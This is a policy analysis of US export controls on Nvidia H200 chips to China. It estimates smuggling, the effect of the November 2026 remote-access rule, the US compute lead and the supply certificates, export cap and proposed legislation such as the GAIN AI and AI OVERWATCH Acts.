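*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Based on the power ratings of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, and without allowing for cooling, that is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if all the chips are H200s and 1.9 million if they are all B200s. The figure is later than Epoch AI's and includes at least some of 2026, so the two may be compatible.

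Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. China's customs data list where a server was made, while Taiwan's list where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The mismatch also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, so Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the remaining servers contain AI chips.

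After a crackdown on smuggling, a smuggled server with B300 chips sold in China for about $1 million in April 2026, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web (2026). By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers, nearly three times the April price in yuan. Even compared with the B300 server at its April price, a legal H200 at $27,000 would provide about twice as much FP8 speed per dollar, although the server price covers more than the chips. Large legal sales would therefore take customers from smugglers. IFP assumed in its forecasts that some Blackwell smuggling would continue if China could buy H200s, but would stop if China could buy the B30A.

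### Rented computing power and the November rule

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting capacity in data centres abroad. If those data centres supply about 30% of the companies' computing power, as Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates, renting adds about 43% to what they have at home. In May, King (2026) suggested in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60%, which would make rented capacity about 38% of the total. Kok and colleagues report an IFP projection, made before the latest restrictions, that the capacity available to Chinese companies abroad would grow from about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

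The American restriction on this trade took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, so it exempts small customers but not a company training a leading model. The rule adds together the capacity of linked sites, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

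Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access could delay a future model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term target for data-centre expansion. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

The restriction raises the net gain from each H200 that reaches China. Before November, a company might have used H200s at home in place of chips it was renting in Malaysia. If it can no longer rent those chips, each H200 adds closer to its full capacity to the company's computing power. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Some of the chips counted in the American share may therefore be serving Chinese customers, and a shortage of B200s in American data centres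 would hurt those customers too.

When a Chinese company stops renting chips, somebody else can use them. Suppose the buyer of an exported H200 gives up rented computing power equal to 30% of the H200's own, and Americans take 80% of what is freed. Americans recover 0.24 units, which reduces their loss from 1.13 to 0.89. China gains 0.7 units, so the ratio of American loss to Chinese gain is about 1.3, instead of the 1.6 it would be if Americans recovered nothing. The same reasoning applies to smuggled chips, since a B300 that smugglers don't buy can go to a legal customer. It doesn't apply to Huawei chips, because American companies don't use them.

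### China's existing stock

The importance of an export also depends on how much computing power China already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the work that Chinese models require. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but their agreement offers limited reassurance because the second estimate depends heavily on one assumption. It starts with about 558,000 H100-equivalents in use and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the total is working at a given time. At 40%, the same method would give 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that the estimate is correct to within an order of magnitude.

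On the central estimate, 600,000 H200s would increase China's stock by about 21%. On the lower one, they would increase it by 43%.

### The American loss and the American lead

Exports can weaken the American position even if no American buyer loses a chip. Suppose the United States adds 10 units of computing power in a year and China adds 1, giving the United States a 10-to-1 lead. If American companies export one more unit to China, using chips that nobody at home wanted, the totals are 10 and 2, and the lead falls to 5 to 1. If the export also leaves American buyers with 1.7 fewer units, the totals are 8.3 and 2, and the lead falls to about 4.2 to 1.

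In general, if the United States starts with *A* units, China starts with *C*, and each of *x* exported units costs Americans *L*,

lead = (A − Lx) ÷ (C + x).

Because *C* is small, adding to it reduces the lead more than subtracting from *A* does. In the example, China's gain cuts the lead from 10 to 5, and the American loss then cuts it only to 4.2. People whose main concern is the lead would object to large exports even if the displacement rate were zero, so the argument over memory stacks is secondary for them.

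Measuring the gap as a difference instead of a ratio makes the American loss look much more important. The gap starts at 9 units, falls to 8 after China's gain, and to 6.3 after the American loss. The American loss therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 2.7 units of decline.

A ratio is the better measure for a race to train larger models, because the computing power used in leading training runs multiplies each year. McGuire puts the increase at 4.2 times a year since 2018. If both countries' training runs grew at that rate and used the same share of their computing power, a tenfold lead would put China about 19 months behind, a fivefold lead about 13 months, and a 4.2-fold lead about 12. The export would shorten the American lead by about six months through China's gain and by only one more month or so through the loss at home. These figures ignore differences in skill and efficiency, which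 can also change who is ahead.

The difference is more useful for comparing how much work each country's AI companies can do for customers. An American company that can't get enough chips to meet demand loses business even if its Chinese competitors are far behind.

An export that barely changes the national ratio could still matter if one capable developer received most of it. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. The first comparison assumes that Beijing would let one developer have 280,000 H200s, which is probably more than all Chinese companies together have received.

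### Forecasts of the American lead

IFP forecast a 21- to 49-fold American lead for chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 exports would reduce that lead to between 1.2- and 6.7-fold, according to the summary of its December 2025 report. The higher figure again assumes full use of FP4.

IFP tested nine scenarios. It assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200 systems as they would have spent on B30As, but get 70% as much computing power for the money. It also assumed that the Chinese government would add as much as $15 billion in subsidies. As in the B30A report, some scenarios held the supply of chips fixed.

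The report contains two small errors, neither of which changes the conclusion. In the detailed results, the American lead falls to between 4.0 and 1.3 at FP8 and to between 6.7 and 2.1 with full use of FP4, but the summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2. The text also attributes both ranges to FP4, although the lower one fits only FP8.

In its earlier report on the B30A, IFP also considered an aggressive scenario in which China would gain slightly more new computing power than the United States. H200 exports would do somewhat less damage because the chips give Chinese companies less for their money.

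All of these forecasts depend on how many chips China buys. The next table shows how the lead changes if it buys fewer. The table sets China's own 2026 output at one unit and the American gain at 21, and uses IFP's estimate that a million H200s equal about four times China's output. The results are rough because IFP made the two estimates in different reports.

| H200s exported | Lead with no American loss | Lead with a loss of 1.7 per unit |
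|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 |
| 89,000 (about the October quarter's sales) | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| 600,000 (the chips in Hong Kong) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 million (about the most BIS would allow) | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Even the October quarter's modest sales would cut the lead by about 25%, almost all of it because of China's gain. The American loss matters only when exports are large. At a million H200s, a loss of 1.7 per unit removes another third of the lead.

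These leads look dramatic partly because they count only one year's chips. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If 72% of that was in the United States and 10% in China, the United States had about 7 times as much existing computing power as China. Adding 600,000 H200s to the Chinese total would have cut that lead to 5.7 times. The lead in new computing power drops much more steeply, from 21 times to 6.2, because China's base is much smaller when only one year's output counts.

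McGuire considered a larger export programme of 3 million H200s in 2026, about 9% of Nvidia's output of computing power that year. China would receive more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025. The programme would be about three times as large as the BIS rule allows, and Beijing has let in far fewer chips.

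### How many H200s reached China

The United States approved far more chips for export to China than were delivered. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports to mainland China and Hong Kong had been minimal, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

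Deliveries grew after that. James reported in August that the American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 H200s but required most of the chips to stay outside mainland China. Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, according to a July report that AsiaOne cites. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

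Nvidia's sales in the October quarter imply a larger number, about 89,000 H200s. Some of these may have been among the chips still in Hong Kong, since buyers could not necessarily bring the chips they bought into the mainland.

Those sales cannot account for most of the Hong Kong stockpile. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported. Yet Kessler's statement implies that few of them had arrived by mid-July. Nvidia or its partners may have stored chips there without completing a sale, or the stockpile may be smaller than AsiaOne's two unnamed sources believed. Nvidia did not respond to questions about the stockpile.

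### The cost of the chips in Hong Kong

The American loss from the Hong Kong chips depends on when Nvidia made them. If all 600,000 came from the stock of about 700,000 that Nvidia had in late 2025, storing them in Hong Kong delayed almost no B200s. If Nvidia made all of them in 2026, they used memory that could have gone into as many as 450,000 B200s.

Nvidia could have made another 350,000 H200s within about three months of restarting production if it matched the rate of early 2026, when IFP counted about 250,000 new ones in roughly two months. At the other extreme, the chips in Hong Kong may include only those first 250,000 new ones, with the rest from old stock.

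| H200s made in 2026 | B200s delayed, maximum | B200s Americans lose, using Micron's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250,000 | 187,500 | 124,500 |
| 600,000 | 450,000 | 299,000 |

The last column uses a displacement rate of 83% and an American share of 80%, and assumes that Americans could power every B200 they received. Even 124,500 B200s would be a substantial loss, equal in FP8 speed to about 283,000 H200s.

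This cost arises at production, so Americans have lost B200s even if the chips never leave Hong Kong and China gains nothing from them. The compute loss ratio is undefined in that case because it divides by China's gain, which is zero.

The risk of stranded chips also affects the expected trade-off before a production run begins. Suppose an H200 order deprives Americans of 1.13 units for each unit it contains, and there is a 50% chance that Beijing will admit the chips. For each unit ordered, China's expected gain is half a unit, but Americans lose 1.13 units whether or not the chips are admitted, which is about 2.3 times as much. Chinese import restrictions therefore protect the American lead, but American buyers may still lose supply.

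Once the chips exist, the gain and loss depend on where they go. If Beijing admits all 600,000 H200s, China gains 1.19 billion teraflops of FP8 computing performance, and Americans lose only the chips they would have bought. If the chips stay in storage, nobody gains. If their owner can send them back to American data centres, Americans could recover up to 600,000 of them. November's high rents suggest at least some cloud companies would want them, though there is little evidence of demand for so many.

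The opportunity cost of releasing the chips to China is therefore their value in the best of those remaining uses, and it no longer includes any B200s.

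## What exporters must prove to regulators about domestic supply

Since January 2026, companies seeking a licence to sell H200s to China have had to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. BIS therefore has to judge the trade-off that IFP tried to estimate. It can demand sales records that outsiders never see, but it does not have to work out whether the United States loses more computing power than China gains. Read literally, the certification rules out even a slight delay to an American order.

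### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act was an earlier attempt to write such a test into law. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed it in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company applying to sell advanced chips to China would have had to certify that:

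- it had published the price and quantity, waited at least 15 business days, and given preference to any American who asked to buy on the same terms;
- it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

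BIS would have had to refuse any application without the certificate.

The first condition, a right of first refusal, can be applied without estimating American demand, because buyers reveal it themselves. If Nvidia planned to sell China 100,000 H200s at $27,000 each and American companies asked for 30,000 at that price, the American companies would get those 30,000. But this helps only buyers who want the chip being exported. An American company waiting for B200s gains nothing from a chance to buy H200s, even if the memory used in the H200s could have gone into the B200s it ordered. The conditions on backlog and capacity had to cover that case.

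Brookings objected that the bill left "backlog" undefined. The term needs a definition because a company that builds to order nearly always has unfilled orders, even when nothing is scarce. The meaning of "comparable" matters just as much. If a Blackwell counted as comparable to an H200, the 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025 would have ruled out every H200 sale. If the two were not comparable, Nvidia could have sold China the H200s that Americans had declined. The Act gave BIS 90 days to write metrics for both a backlog and a loss of capacity, so officials would have had to settle these points before the test was of much use.

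The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The final defence bill omitted it, as Lawfare notes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied to remove it, with White House backing. Banks told Huang at a December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million on the effort.

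### The two certificates in the BIS rule

In its January rule, BIS turned the GAIN AI Act's conditions on delay and capacity into two certificates that the exporter must support with data. It left out the Act's right of first refusal and its ban on better prices abroad, so WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) is only partly right that the rule incorporated the Act's core principles.

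For the first certificate, the exporter must show that there is enough of the product in the United States. It must also promise not to fill Chinese orders if that would cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" for use in the United States, after allowing for normal lead times. The promise covers all the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia would break it by delaying a US order for a B300 or, on IFP's reading, a gaming card.

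For the second certificate, the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not divert "global foundry capacity" that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users, including other companies' customers. According to IFP, these chips include phone processors, so an exporter would fail the test even if its H200s took wafers only from Apple.

Both certificates protect the supply of chips for use in the United States. The GAIN AI Act would have protected American buyers wherever they planned to install the chips. IFP thinks that a data centre abroad might still qualify under the BIS rule if it serves users in the United States.

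BIS does not define "foundry capacity" in the rule. If "foundry" has its usual meaning of a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, the second certificate does not cover memory production at SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, although memory is the scarce input in IFP's ratio of 1.7. IFP reads the rule more broadly, because the export regulations count high-bandwidth memory among advanced-node chips. Under the narrower reading, an H200 order that took memory from Nvidia's own B200s would still violate the first certificate, but an order that took memory from Google's TPUs might violate neither.

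### Strict and loose readings

Read strictly, the certificates would bar nearly all new production for China during a shortage. If memory supply is fixed, making 100,000 H200s delays Nvidia's later deliveries by about four days, and making even one delays them slightly, by less than four seconds. A new H200 could therefore qualify only if its parts were surplus. Chips already in stock could qualify if no American wanted them and Nvidia did not use scarce parts to replace them.

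The strict reading applies even without IFP's assumption that every memory stack in an exported chip would otherwise have gone to an American buyer. If suppliers made 95% of the memory for an order on top of their planned output, the other 5% could still delay an American chip. The strict reading therefore blocks some exports that would have very little effect on American buyers.

A loose reading would block no exports. If American customers had been waiting a year for Blackwells, Nvidia could call a year the normal lead time, and a chip that arrived within 12 months would not count as late. It could also quote new customers a later delivery date and then meet it. For the second certificate, Nvidia could reserve some of TSMC's capacity for H200s in advance and argue that no American order had a claim on it. It could also cite Howell's argument that the H200 and Rubin have separate supply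 chains. An official who accepted these arguments would in effect be assuming either that supply grows to meet every order or that nobody else would have used the capacity.

BIS could choose a standard between these extremes by setting a maximum delay. A one-day maximum would let Nvidia make up to about 24,000 new H200s for China, and a one-week maximum up to about 170,000, assuming that memory supply is fixed and that every stack would otherwise go into a B200. The rule does not set a maximum delay or explain how to calculate a normal lead time.

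### The cap at half of American sales

The rule also caps exports of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount American customers have received for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP and counts American shipments from the product's commercial launch to the date of the licence application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the rule allows one H200 export for every two American sales.

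IFP estimated past sales from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumed that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States. IFP's result implies a worldwide total of 2.1 million H200s:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500.

The same method gives a cap of about 29,600 for AMD's MI325X, the other main chip covered by the rule, and a combined cap of about 817,000. IFP put the upper limit at about one million in case sales or the American share were higher than it assumed.

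CNAS estimates the cap at about 900,000. If that figure covers only H200s, American customers must have received twice that many, or 1.8 million, which is 86% of IFP's worldwide total. With the same total, the American share would have to be about 92% to reach the upper end of IFP's estimate of the cap. The estimates differ because outside analysts are uncertain about past sales, but Nvidia has the records to settle the question. An applicant must tell BIS how many units it has shipped in the United States, so BIS should not need an estimate.

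None of these figures measures how scarce chips are today. American customers bought most of their H200s before Blackwells became widely available, and those old sales still count towards the cap. The cap doesn't depend on how busy TSMC's factories are now or how many American companies are waiting for chips.

The cap can allow more exports of a scarce chip than of one in surplus. If Americans bought 2 million of an older chip that is now sold out, the cap would allow exports of a million. Those exports could delay many American orders, because the maker would have to use scarce memory to produce more. If Americans bought only 100,000 of another older chip, the cap would allow exports of only 50,000, even if 300,000 more sat unsold with no American buyers.

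A shortage can raise the cap. When Americans can't get Blackwells and buy H200s instead, Nvidia may export one more chip for every two they buy. The effect was small at the end of 2025. Even if all 23,000 Hopper chips sold that quarter had been H200s for American buyers, the cap would have risen by only 11,500. It would rise faster if high rents in late 2026 led American cloud companies to order H200s in large numbers.

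The cap limits the harm a mistaken certificate can cause, since it rules out at least half of the two million or more H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. But a million new H200s could still displace up to 750,000 B200s.

### Checking the certificates

IAPS and CNAS both argue that BIS cannot check what exporters certify about supply. This is plausible partly because other companies hold much of the evidence. Nvidia knows its own orders but not what TSMC would do with the capacity if a Chinese order disappeared, so it can't certify from its own records that its exports won't reduce supply to other designers' American customers.

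BIS has the power to investigate, and under the rule it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certificates, "using any methods it deems appropriate". The only independent check that the rule specifies is of the chips' speed, memory and bandwidth. Before export, an American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory does not check order books or factory schedules.

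BIS also seems to have expected little extra paperwork. It estimated that the rule would add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of work a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to document Nvidia's order backlog and the alternative uses of TSMC's capacity, though such estimates are often a formality.

IFP proposes a much more demanding review, with questions for exporters, TSMC and the memory makers. The table shortens the most useful questions and matches each to the assumption it would test.

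| Who would answer | Question | What the answer would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | What prices did it offer Chinese and American customers over the past six months? | Whether finished chips have an American buyer |
| Exporter | Which products would use the parts if there were no Chinese order? | The exchange rate between chips |
| Memory makers | Is the relevant memory fully committed for the next 12 months, and what share of demand can they meet? | Whether memory is scarce, and the displacement rate |
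| TSMC | How full are the relevant wafer and packaging lines, and how far does demand exceed capacity? | Whether wafers or packaging are scarce |
| TSMC | Would other American customers want the freed capacity? | The American share |
| TSMC | Would the order delay the conversion of older lines to newer processes? | How far the H200 competes with Rubin |

Nvidia's most important answer could be which chips it would otherwise have made with the memory. By Micron's figures, Americans lose more computing power than China gains if the memory would have gone into B200s, but less if it would have gone into B300s. Nvidia could use its production plans to show which chips it would have made, and BIS could compare those plans with the company's confirmed orders.

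IFP also proposes that BIS ask for delivery times over the past 24 months. Those figures would show whether a "normal" wait was already the result of a shortage, but not how much of the wait was due to exports, because American demand has grown over the same period.

Even full answers would leave two assumptions uncertain. IFP would ask where American customers plan to install the chips but not whether those sites have electricity, so BIS could also ask when each site will have power. The question for memory makers covers only the next 12 months. For longer contracts, BIS would also need to know whether a supplier would build a new plant because of the Chinese order. The supplier's investment plans with and without that order would be better evidence of this than its current utilization.

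BIS has less influence over TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung than over Nvidia, because they are not applying for a licence. They would also have to disclose information about other customers. IFP suggests that BIS consider whether missing information is itself a reason to refuse a licence. Refusing on those grounds would encourage Nvidia to press its suppliers for answers, but BIS could then block a harmless sale because a supplier did not respond.

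The certificates may also arrive too late to protect American supply. An exporter can submit them at any point before export, as long as it promised to do so in its application, and by then it may already have made the chips. To protect that supply, BIS would have to review the plan before Nvidia committed the memory, and preferably before it ordered the wafers.

### How BIS applied the test in 2026

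According to the best public evidence, BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May 2026. That is 62,000 more than IFP's central estimate of the combined cap, but less than IFP's upper estimate. If all the chips were H200s or MI325Xs and BIS enforced the cap, American sales must have been higher than IFP assumed. But the total may include other models, and BIS may have approved some of the chips before the rule took effect.

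The approvals also suggest that BIS did not interpret the certificates as strictly as it could have. If all the approved chips were H200s, at least 179,000 would have had to come from newer production, because Nvidia's old stock was about 700,000, and suppliers said at the time that their capacity was sold out. AMD's share of the approved total could account for part of the 179,000.

An approval is still weak evidence of how BIS judged supply, because these chips had not shipped and the exporter may not have submitted its certificates yet. BIS has not publicly explained how it assessed supply in any of these cases, and there is no public sign that it refused an application because American customers were waiting. The supply test may have had little effect because Beijing limited imports.

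Lawfare reports a more basic objection from McGuire, who thinks the rule's safeguards will not stop China's AI industry from closing the gap with the United States. McGuire would ban all AI chip exports to China, which would make the supply certificates unnecessary.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has been considering a test that the government would have to carry out itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), introduced in December, would require BIS to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it, along with its own certification and the analysis behind it. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale.

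BIS would have had to certify that supplies of high-bandwidth memory and other major parts were enough to meet "the entirety of the demand" from Americans. Micron was far from meeting its customers' demand at the time, so BIS could hardly have certified this. The requirement would have blocked exports of even finished H200s.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, is less strict. BIS would have to certify that a licence would not harm the defence industrial base, including the availability of chips and their major parts to Americans. A licence to export H200s that were sitting unsold in a warehouse could meet that condition.

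Both versions would also require BIS to certify that the export would not harm the American advantage over China in total installed computing power. An H200 that adds to China's total reduces that advantage even if no American buyer wanted the chip. Read literally, this condition would block almost any useful export, whatever its effect on American supply.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version after BIS issued the January rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. In July, Sen. Jim Banks (2026) announced that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. That version required the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity.

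House and Senate leaders then agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would ban exports of Blackwells to China for 18 months. Faisal reports that Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for less advanced chips such as the H200. Neither article mentions a certification about American supply. If negotiators removed that certification, the exporter's own certificates under the January rule would remain the main supply test for H200s.
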